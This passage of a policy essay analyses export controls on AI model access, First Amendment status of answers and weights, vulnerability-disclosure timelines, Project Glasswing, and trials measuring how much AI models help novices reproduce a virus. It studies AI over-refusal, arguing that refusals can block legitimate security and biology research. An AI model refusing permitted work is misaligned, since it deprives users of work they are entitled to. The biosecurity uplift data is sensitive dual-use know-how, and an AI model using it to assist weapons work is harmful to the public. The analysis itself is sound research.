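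Commerce could reply that someone who collects enough answers has in effect obtained the model. Anthropic has warned that Chinese developers use distillation to copy its models' abilities. *Harvard Law Review* answers with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the version that a computer runs, yet the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is weaker if distillation is much easier than reconstructing source code. Even then, the risk would justify limits on people who send huge numbers of questions, not on a Canadian programmer working on legal software.

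In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the case for the directive. Export law has always covered intangible technology, and if officials think that foreigners could unlock dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop the export first and settle the technical questions later. This is a good reason to act quickly only if there was an export to stop.

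The government would have a stronger case against particular answers. An answer plainly reaches the user, and Rozenshtein thinks it could arguably count as technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. But the letter named two models and no controlled items. It also cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, although the letter applied to users from every country. Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

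*Harvard Law Review* also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software. This fits badly with its main argument, because it is hard to call software published if its users never receive it. The government might also have used emergency economic powers, which the Treasury has used to stop Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has barred using those powers against "informational materials", which arguably include AI answers.

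Export law fits model weights best, since anyone who copies the weights has the model itself. But Anthropic does not send its weights to customers, so a control limited to weights would have mainly affected its foreign staff. Rozenshtein points out that some of those employees might have been needed to fix the safeguards.

The critics have the better reading of the existing rules on access. The controls ended a week after Legion sued, so the court had little time to rule. Bernstein and Fouchier had also lost their chance of a final ruling when the government gave way.

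### Are answers and weights speech?

Even if an answer or a set of weights is an export, the First Amendment may limit how the government can restrict it. The encryption cases suggested that source code is protected speech, but in February 2026 the Third Circuit took a narrower view. Defense Distributed had challenged a New Jersey law that makes it a crime to provide unlicensed people in the state with files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. The court agreed that code can be speech but refused to assume that it always is. Anyone claiming protection must show that the law restricts a use of code that communicates ideas, and code that only makes a machine do something is not protected.

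The judges rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison between code and a musical score because people always use a score expressively, whereas code can simply perform a task. They upheld the dismissal of the company's case because it had not given enough facts about its files to show that the First Amendment covered them, but they did not decide that gun files are never speech.

In August, Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argues that courts should treat code as speech if it communicates, and consider what else the code does only when they decide how far the government may regulate it. The order matters because under the Third Circuit's approach, a government might never have to justify its restriction. The petition adds that a federal court in Florida adopted that approach within two weeks.

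Under either approach, an AI answer in plain English has a stronger claim to First Amendment protection than code, since a person reads it and it does nothing by itself. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that AI outputs are speech rather than conduct, and that treating them as conduct would let the government determine what a model may say. The main difficulty is that no person wrote the answer, so protection might have to rest on the user's interest in receiving information or on the developer's choices in shaping the model.

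The form of the answer also matters. The Third Circuit cited an older case that called a book about mushrooms pure thought and expression but called aeronautical charts technical tools. An explanation of how radar works is more like the book, while a file ready for a machine tool is more like the charts. AI agents also send commands directly to other computers, and the Second Circuit has held that instructions a programmer communicates only to a computer are never speech.

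Even if courts treat answers as speech, the government can still restrict some of them. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that code for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted what the code did. Courts might uphold a narrow rule against answers that would help build a particular weapon for the same reason. The June order would be much harder to defend. It blocked every answer to every foreigner, gave no reason and was to last "until further notice", which left officials the kind of discretion that troubled the judges in Bernstein's case.

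Weights are harder to call speech, because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument or even as a program. They resemble object code, and the judges in Bernstein's case took no position on whether object code is expression. Researchers exchange weights to study them, though, which might be enough for the Third Circuit to call them speech in some cases. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but thinks any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections regardless. That seems prudent, since a government that blocks the release of a model's weights also blocks whatever people would have used the model to say or learn.

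### New rules on chips and weights

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security made a rule about remote access to computing power, not to models. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips to overseas data centres that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. A data centre that starts supplying such companies later also needs a licence. The bureau wants to stop these companies from renting abroad the chips they cannot freely buy.

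To limit this remote service, the bureau attached the licence to a physical product rather than declaring that renting computing power was itself an export. This suggests that the bureau prefers to control an actual item when it writes a general rule, though it does not settle the argument about Fable 5.

The same document formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 and which would have put model weights on the control list. The bureau never enforced the rule and had announced in May 2025 that it was dropping it. The United States therefore has no general control written for weights, although the June letter showed that the government can still order one company to get a licence.

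China's draft Announcement No. 48, from October 2026, would limit exports of model weights. These limits could stop a company from sending a new model abroad, but they would come too late for models already online. As Khawam writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

### A rule about foreigners that stopped Americans too

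Some parts of export control suit AI answers well. A dangerous design is equally useful whether a person or a model wrote it, so it makes sense to base the rules on content. A hosted model also has an operator who can block an answer before the user sees it. The old concern about know-how applies too. The Law Reform Institute expects future models to act as technical consultants that improve a design and solve problems as they come up. That would make them more like the experienced colleague who worried the National Academies panel than like a paper.

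The rules also work reasonably well inside AI companies, which know who their employees are. Staff may use unreleased models that are more capable than the public versions and have fewer safeguards. The institute recommends that companies adopt the kind of written plans universities and defence contractors already use for controlled technology, which cover staff screening, training and records of who used what.

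Licensing fits public chatbots much less well. An applicant for an export licence normally describes the item and names the recipient, but nobody can describe a conversation before it happens. While the engineer in Ohio knew her student, an AI company may know little more about a user than an email address and an apparent location. Sometimes the user reaches the model through other software and never logs in to it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses to look for internal tools and automated agents that might pass a foreign employee's requests to a restricted model.

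Export controls depend on telling foreigners from Americans, and in June Anthropic could not do that. A rule about foreigners therefore kept Americans from using the models in their own country, which is not what export law is for. A company that can't tell its users' nationality can block dangerous answers for everyone, which makes the measure an ordinary output restriction, or it can find out who its users are before giving them more access. Commerce took the second approach on 26 June, when it let named organisations and their foreign staff use Mythos 5. That was practical for a list of known organisations, but it would be harder for Fable 5, which had been available to hundreds of millions of people. Those most interested in controlled information would also have the most reason to lie about their nationality.

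## Which arguments for open publication apply to AI answers?

An AI company that cannot tell its users apart has to decide what its model may tell anyone. People who want the model to answer freely often borrow arguments for open science. Publication lets other people check a result and build on it, gives defenders a chance to prepare, and helps the public hold powerful institutions to account. Some people also think they have a right to know things, whatever they plan to do with them. A journal article can serve all these purposes, but a private answer from a model serves some much better than others.

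### What one person can do with an answer

Other people need to see a result because its authors, or the press, may get it wrong. When the NSABB questioned the H5N1 researchers, it learned that the altered virus was less lethal than news reports had suggested. The meeting was closed, so checking a result does not always require publishing it, but someone besides the researchers has to see the work. Cryptographers rely on checking even more, because they trust a cipher only after many experts have tried and failed to break it.

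A private answer gets no such scrutiny. The user is often the only person who sees it, and may have asked because they could not work it out themselves. The argument is stronger when people use a model to check published research. If a reviewer asks a model to look for mistakes in a virology paper and the model refuses, the restriction makes it harder to check work that others rely on.

Publication also lets strangers build on a result. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, list faster scientific progress among the advantages of openness, along with wider access, error detection and reproducible results. An AI answer reaches one person, like advice from a colleague, and adds to science only if that person uses it in published work. Scientists learn a great deal from colleagues, so the argument from scientific progress still has some force for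 AI answers.

Publicity can also force institutions to change course. The Patent Office withdrew its secrecy order on George Davida's cipher device after newspapers took up the story. The security expert Bruce Schneier argued in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007) that software companies have little reason to fix security flaws until the flaws become a public embarrassment, because the harm falls mostly on customers. A private AI answer creates no such pressure unless the user shares it. The argument applies better to the rules behind the answers. An AI company can publish which subjects its model refuses, how often it refuses and whether it tells users when it does, and little of this would help anyone build a weapon.

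Of these arguments, the right to know applies best to AI answers, since a person learns as much from a private answer as from the same words in print. Schneier wanted enough information to judge and protect his own security, whether he was choosing software or a political party. But judging a risk usually takes less detail than creating one. A bank's customers can learn that its app is unsafe without seeing the code a thief would use to empty their accounts. Google's security research team, Project Zero (2019), made a similar distinction in a trial that it added to its policy in 2025. Within a week of reporting a flaw in a product, it announced that it had done so, but it kept the technical details for later.

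### When does publication help defenders more than attackers?

A paper that teaches defenders something usually teaches attackers too. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a way to weigh the two effects. Their questions run roughly as follows:

1. Would attackers get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other?
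2. Could they use it? They have to find the work, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out, such as money, equipment or skill.
3. Would defenders have had the knowledge anyway, and could they use it?
4. How many more people would work on a defence once they knew about the danger?
5. Is an effective defence possible?
6. Can the defence reach everyone who needs it at a bearable cost?

Publishing a paper most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use it but not skilled enough to do without it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into the zone depends on what the researchers release. A theoretical insight helps people who could almost have reached it themselves, while finished code helps beginners.

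Shevlane and Dafoe reject the popular argument that publishing does no harm because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasons like this, everything gets published. They suggest asking instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" The same objection applies to an AI company that lets its model answer a dangerous question because a rival's model would answer it.

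The last two questions on the list explain most of the differences between fields.

| What researchers publish | Can anyone build a defence? | How does the defence spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | Usually, often within weeks | By automatic update, or at once on a website |
| A way to copy a building's master key from an ordinary key | Yes, but only by giving up master keys | Lock by lock |
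| A method for making a virus | Sometimes | Through vaccines or treatment, person by person |
| A method for enriching uranium | Hardly at all | Through shelters, whose builders learn nothing from it |

A patch can completely remove the danger from a software flaw, but viruses have no equivalent fix. HIV still had no vaccine when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote. Supporters of the H5N1 papers pointed to surveillance and vaccines for influenza, but even there, protection takes much longer to reach people than a software update does.

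Shevlane and Dafoe expected misuse of AI research to be harder to defend against than software flaws, because AI can exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Software that detects fakes might help, but running it on every call could mean surveillance and false alarms.

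The framework deals only with security. It leaves out economic growth, scientific progress and civilian control over science, so a paper that helps attackers more than defenders might still be worth publishing.

A private answer reaches only the person who asked, whereas a published paper reaches attackers and defenders together. When an attacker asks, defenders learn only what the company notices in its records, and when a defender asks, attackers learn nothing. The same answer can therefore be entirely harmful or entirely useful depending on who gets it, and a company that could reliably tell the two groups apart could help defenders without helping attackers. A journal with public readers can't do this, though people who find software flaws can do something similar by telling the software's maker first.

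### Ninety days to fix a flaw

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker, then publishes the details after a fix appears or a deadline passes. The practice grew out of a long dispute over whether to publish flaws openly. According to Smith's *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called open publication "information anarchy" in 2001. Culp thought everyone would be safer if researchers kept the details to themselves.

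According to Schneier, companies fixed security flaws only when researchers published the full details. Companies ignored private reports and sometimes threatened to sue, and they called a flaw theoretical when researchers announced it without the details. He thinks coordinated disclosure works because companies still face the threat of publication.

Schneier was campaigning for full disclosure, but Google's researchers had a similar experience. For more than a decade they let software makers choose when to publish. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Google's Project Zero then set a 90-day deadline, and by July 2025 makers had met it for 95.5% of the flaws reported to them. The deadline probably explains much of the improvement, but some companies put Project Zero's reports ahead of others that had no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying other fixes.

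During a delay of this kind, the person who can fix the problem knows about it, and the secrecy has an end date. When an AI model refuses to explain a flaw to a user, the product's maker usually isn't told, and the refusal has no end date that would give the maker a deadline.

AI has also made the delays harder to justify. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Her team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and attackers can search just as quickly. Three days later, Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it would cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January. It explained that the old norms were based on the assumption that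 people would write fixes at human speed and that two people would rarely find the same flaw.

The two teams still disagree about when to publish full technical details after a fix comes out. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days, so that users have time to install the fix. Project Zero has dropped its own 30-day wait, because attackers with AI can work out the flaw from the fix almost at once. If Project Zero is right, waiting mainly keeps the details from defenders who lack the time to do that analysis.

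### What OpenAI held back in 2019

OpenAI borrowed the idea of staged disclosure for its language model GPT-2. In February 2019 it released a small version and withheld the trained weights of the larger ones, because people might use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news stories. It called its plan to release the model in stages "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using an older term for coordinated disclosure.

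Its critics used arguments from computer security too. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first said such models were not dangerous, but when his team released one, he said they were dangerous and that researchers therefore needed access to them. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code so that others could study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, made their own version of GPT-2 and released it to show that withholding the original was futile. Gokaslan also objected that OpenAI was waiting several months, when software flaws were often disclosed after about one.

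OpenAI released larger versions during the year, watched for misuse, and published the full model in November. GPT-2 was weak by later standards, so the caution may have been unnecessary, but the nine-month delay did little harm. Wasil and colleagues point out that a developer can reverse a decision to withhold but not a decision to release.

The plan was weak on defence. A delay gives a software maker time to write a patch, but no patch could make people less ready to believe fluent text. Detection software was the nearest thing to a defence, but Grover's creators found that when they used a detector to filter out the fake articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to catch. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same filtering.

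### Giving Mythos Preview to defenders first

The comparison with computer security fits the next well-known case of a withheld model much better, because the danger came from software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. It gave the model to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added about 150 organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

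Anthropic was withholding both the model and thousands of serious flaws that the model had already found. It handled the flaws through coordinated disclosure. They included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it.

How much the restriction achieved depends partly on how far ahead the model was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separated finding a flaw from writing an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend on this index, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

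The jump in finding flaws is less certain. At 21 large organisations, newly recorded serious flaws in May were 262% above the 2025 baseline. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

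This pattern makes the restriction look more sensible than its critics suggested. The model was clearly better than public models at producing exploits, which attackers need. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, and they could already do that quite well with public models. But exploits also help defenders, because a working attack proves that a suspected flaw is real and saves people from investigating false alarms.

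The harder problem was getting fixes written. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that people could not verify and patch them fast enough. Some maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Coopersmith's post to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), gave figures showing that maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws as of 22 May. By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard (2026) showed 629 patches for 5,087 reports. The share patched had risen from 6% to 12%, but a patch protects users only once they install it.

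Shevlane and Dafoe reasonably called software flaws easy to patch, since serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average. But flaws are harder to patch when thousands arrive together. Companies working on their own code did better. Customers of Anthropic's security tool fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could use.

The deadlines did not solve this either. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws had passed its 90-day limit without publication, and gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. The extension is kind to overworked volunteers, but if Schneier is right that makers act because they fear publication, they will feel less pressure from later deadlines.

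Defenders had the model to themselves for about nine weeks, less than the 90 days that Anthropic was then giving maintainers to fix a single flaw. In late May Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model publicly. Less than three weeks later it released Fable 5, relying on its cybersecurity filters, which were meant to extend the defenders' head start.

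### Taking a company's word for it

Withholding the model also made Anthropic's statements about it hard to check. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted an expert who suspected hype because nobody outside the company could evaluate the model or see what role people had played in finding the flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that the company was asking for trust instead of releasing details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's review gives him some support on finding flaws, but not on exploits.

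Outsiders did get some ways to check Anthropic's claims. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model with special access, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. For each flaw, Anthropic also publishes a hash, which is a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can confirm that the two match. A match shows that the company did not change the description after publishing the hash, but not that the flaw was serious.

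Partners had at first asked for confidentiality agreements. Anthropic loosened them in May so that findings could be shared more widely, as Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* reported. Financial regulators had privately pressed for this because the programme left most of them out, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. A small group of defenders is easier to trust, but it excludes others who have systems to protect.

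### The paper is still in the library

The NSABB asked for cuts to the H5N1 papers to keep the methods out of the public record. When a model declines to explain a published method, the user can still read the paper, ask a colleague about it and write a reply. Refusing to explain material that is already public therefore hinders science much less than redaction does, and the arguments that others need to check and build on results are much weaker here.

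The same fact weakens the case for refusing, since an attacker can use the library too. A refusal does some good only if attackers depend on the model more than legitimate users do. They may, because a careful explanation from a model lets people use a paper they could not have followed alone, which brings less skilled attackers into Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone. A refusal may stop an amateur but delay a trained virologist by only an afternoon. Researchers have begun to measure how much models help amateurs. But students, and scientists moving into a new field, need much the same explanations as amateurs, so a refusal hinders them more than it hinders experts.

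### When the model has the only answer

People can't look up an answer in a library if the answer is new. If Claude had refused to look for flaws in OpenBSD, the maintainers could not have looked up the 27-year-old flaw elsewhere, because nobody had reported it in all that time. Someone might still have found it later.

More research may soon work this way. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2026) describes AI systems that propose hypotheses, plan experiments and carry out research with little supervision. It mentions newly designed bacteriophages among recent results from AI in biology. These viruses infect bacteria and could help treat antibiotic-resistant infections, but a safety classifier is likely to block requests to design viruses.

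Blocking such a project is more like refusing a grant than redacting a paper, because the work stops before there is a result. It is weaker than the 2026 funding ban, since the researcher can try another model or do the work by hand. But it is harder to judge than a redaction, because the company has no finding to weigh against the danger. Lost discoveries are also hard to count, because a project that ends with a refusal produces no paper. The worry rests mainly on what models can now do rather than on known losses.

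The harm from refusals will vary by field. Tomašev and colleagues argue that ideas are becoming almost free while laboratory tests remain slow and expensive. A new drug molecule from a model may be the start of ten years of trials, and a laboratory with more candidates than it can test may lose little if a model withholds one. In software, a computer can often check the result quickly, so the model's answer may be most of the discovery. Refusals in computer security can therefore hold back a lot of useful work, but attackers can also use the same answers very quickly. Anthropic expected its safeguards to interfere with some legitimate security work, and in October 2026 it set up three levels of access with fewer blocks for professionals who qualify.

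An AI model's answer to a user does not make a new finding public, though. If the user keeps the finding private, nobody else can check it or build on it, and if it is a software flaw, the software's maker doesn't learn about it. The case for openness is much stronger when the user intends to publish the result or report the flaw. A trusted access programme could offer fewer refusals to users who commit to doing so, much as American export rules exempt research that scientists intend to publish.

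## How much does one more source of dangerous information add?

It costs little to spare some researchers a refusal if the refusal was preventing little harm. The harm that a source of information adds is roughly:

added harm = number of attempts × (chance of success with the source − chance of success with the next best source) × harm per success

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of people who try to make a weapon would succeed with papers alone. With a closed model, which people can use only through the company that runs it, 3% would succeed. With a model that anyone can download for free, 2.5% would.

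Compared with papers, the closed model adds 100 × (3% − 1%) = 2 expected successes. But the people it refuses will use the free model if they can, rather than go back to papers. Refusal therefore averts only 100 × (3% − 2.5%) = 0.5 expected successes, and the other 2.5 happen anyway. If each success killed 1,000 people, the refusals would save 500 lives on average.

The larger figure is still useful because it is the number of successes that would be averted if no model answered. Suppose a second company runs an equally good closed model. If only one company refuses, it averts nothing because people will switch to its rival, but if both refuse, they avert 0.5 successes. This is a numerical version of Shevlane and Dafoe's objection to the excuse that somebody else will publish anyway.

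When a company's model refuses a question, the next best source depends on who is asking. Someone who has never heard of downloadable models may still turn to a search engine, while people who know about them may lose very little. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about preparing patient samples, but four free models answered it, and an expert graded two of their answers above an older Claude model's.

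The formula also assumes that the source does not change how many people try or how much damage each success does. If the closed model led another 20 people to try by making the project look feasible, there would be 120 × 3% = 3.6 successes with the model and 2.5 without it. Refusal would then avert 1.1 successes, more than twice as many as before.

### The hydrogen bomb article

A model adds no risk by repeating public information only if the person would have found the information anyway, understood it and known that it was right. In that case, the difference between the two chances of success in the formula is zero, as people often imply when they say that repeating public information adds no risk.

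The 1979 case over *The Progressive* magazine's article on the hydrogen bomb was largely about this question. Howard Morland, a freelance writer on energy and nuclear weapons, said his information was in the public domain. In February his editors sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that a significant part was secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

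In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the magazine argued that any diligent person could find the data in Morland's article. The government replied that some of it had never appeared in print, and that the danger lay in explaining certain concepts together for the first time. Judge Warren found that public sources suggested several possible designs, but that none correctly described the type the United States used. He also gave weight to Morland's skill in recognising which facts were relevant, asking the right questions and making the right guesses.

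Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he worried that the article might speed up a medium-sized country's work by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". As an example, he cited French physicists of the late 1930s, who left an apparently elementary idea out of their work on the chain reaction. Other physicists took about a year to notice the omission.

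Other experts thought Morland had added much less. *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the magazine's own account, quotes technical experts who believed an independent panel might well conclude that many competent scientists could work out the same things from public documents. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, told MPR (1979) that the *Milwaukee Sentinel* had sent a reporter to look in public libraries. But *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979) reports that Energy Department officials suspected scientists at government laboratories of helping the writers of the hydrogen bomb stories. If the officials were right, the case is weaker evidence of what an outsider can assemble alone.

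The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The government dropped the case after newspapers published the information, and the article ran that November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. No appeals court ruled on Warren's reasoning.

Warren and the magazine's experts could both have been right. If competent physicists could reconstruct the design, the article added little for a country that had such physicists but more for one without them. Putting public facts together creates new danger when few of the people who want the result could do it themselves.

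A complete explanation of a technology can help someone copy it more than a sample would. The House Committee on Government Operations recalled a Navy lawyer who testified in 1950 about a secret paint for ships' hulls. He said that someone given a barrel of the paint could not copy it within a reasonable time, but he wanted the patent application kept secret because it was "a book which tells the complete story".

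An AI model can do much of the selecting and connecting that Warren credited to Morland, and do it for anyone who asks. So the claim that repeating public information adds no risk is roughly true when a user asks for one well-known fact, but much weaker when the user asks a model to collect scattered facts, identify which are correct and put them in order. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (October 2026) described tests of whether AI agents can recreate biology software from limited public information. If they can, withholding part of a method gives less protection than it used to.

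Suppressing information can also confirm it. When Warren ruled that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb, he let foreign governments know that Morland was largely right. A model's refusal reveals less, because models also refuse many harmless questions.

### What a paper leaves out

Even a complete and correct explanation may not be enough for someone who has never worked in a laboratory, because they lack tacit knowledge. This kind of knowledge is why the 1982 National Academies panel worried more about long visits than about papers.

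*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio (2026), distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge. Some is judgement that an expert could put into words but usually doesn't, such as why one approach is likely to fail. Some is muscle memory, and some is spread across a team in which each member knows a different part of the job.

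They also sort the skills by how long people take to learn them. They estimate that a beginner needs days to learn basic hand techniques with a supervisor, or weeks alone. Learning to follow a whole procedure in order and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years.

A paper helps least with the judgement that experienced people rarely put into words. Every reader gets the same text, which usually describes the attempt that worked. An AI assistant that answers follow-up questions can ask what the user did, look at a photograph and suggest what went wrong. It can't supply muscle memory, though it may help the user practise sensibly. An experienced colleague would do this better, but a person with bad intentions may not have one to ask.

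Researchers study how to put experts' judgement into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) gave novice tutors different written accounts of what experienced tutors know, some of them drawn out by a model, and compared how well the novices then responded to students' mistakes. Models still have difficulty with this kind of knowledge in laboratory work. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory procedures, found that models did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence but worse when a task called for an expert's sense of which approach was best.

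### 153 novices in a laboratory

In early tests of uplift, people wrote plans and graders scored the text. RAND (2024) found that the troubling answers models gave about biological attacks mostly matched information already on the internet. OpenAI ran a similar experiment, and Walsh (2024) described the dispute over its statistics. The chatbot users' advantage would have been statistically significant if OpenAI had not applied a correction.

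More recent models help novices a good deal with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with access (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). One test, which asked for long written answers about virology, showed no such gain.

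*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run in a real laboratory, of whether the advantage carries over to physical work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus.

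The researchers randomly chose 77 people to have access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Everyone got four hours of training in how to use models before learning which group they were in. Nobody taught them the laboratory work or told them which materials to use, and the people who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

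The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Each ratio in the table is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them, so 1 means no difference.

| Result | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
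| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The first row shows no significant difference, but its interval runs from models cutting the success rate by three quarters to models more than doubling it. Only nine people finished all the core tasks, so one or two more successes in either group would have changed the estimate considerably. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% to succeed without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

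The other results lean towards a small benefit. People with models grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the tasks. The result for regular attenders is significant on its own, but it is one of several secondary comparisons and excludes people who dropped out, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers chose a statistical model that combined all five tasks. It produced the estimate of 1.42 in the last row and a probability of about 86% that there was some benefit. It also suggested that an increase of more than 2.6 times was unlikely.

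In the invented example, the closed model tripled the success rate of people who had only papers, which is a larger effect than this trial makes plausible for novices using models from mid-2025. If the rate rose from 1% to 1.42%, a 1.42-fold increase, 100 attempts would yield 0.42 extra successes instead of 2. Even that figure overstates what one company could prevent by refusing, because the trial's comparison group could not use any AI model.

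Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show how to move one's hands. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to the models came to see them as less helpful, while those without access came to think they would be more helpful. Participants who used the models more did not get better results at growing cells.

The trial left out some of what a real attacker would have to do. The researchers supplied the laboratory and an inventory that contained the right materials, and participants did not have to join the separate tasks into one continuous project.

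### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

One explanation for the result is that the models gave good instructions that the novices could not carry out. In that case, tacit knowledge would be a real barrier, and better models might not help much. Another explanation is that the instructions were wrong.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans tried to separate the two in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on the DNA assembly task. Before doing any work by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a stock and pick a method for joining them. A person can do this entirely on a computer, so it should have suited the models well.

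Fewer people failed because of poor manual skill than the original data suggested. In that data, 56 of the 60 people with models who asked for materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. Many of the 56, however, had asked for several pieces, of which only some were right. By their last attempt, 27 of the 60 were using the wrong pieces, and four more had the right pieces but the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose attempt could have worked, 12 succeeded. The success rate at the manual stage was therefore 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 had started correctly.

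The 41% is probably somewhat too high. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that some who chose wrongly might have failed later anyway. Still, 31 of the 60 went wrong before manual skill could determine the outcome. In the conversations, the models often gave incorrect advice, which a novice had little chance of spotting.

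Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect future trials to show more uplift, though nobody has yet shown it in this laboratory. Better advice removes one cause of failure, but 17 of the 29 people who started correctly still failed.

The trial offers some support for SecureBio's view that lack of experience is a weak barrier. More than half of the people with only the internet taught themselves to grow cells, a skill that students usually learn from a mentor. Jia and colleagues make a similar point, noting that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022. Most of those graduates had teachers, so the novices in the trial are better evidence of what someone can learn alone. Although the novices did fairly well at growing cells,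 they did badly at the whole sequence.

### Can the 2026 models plan an experiment?

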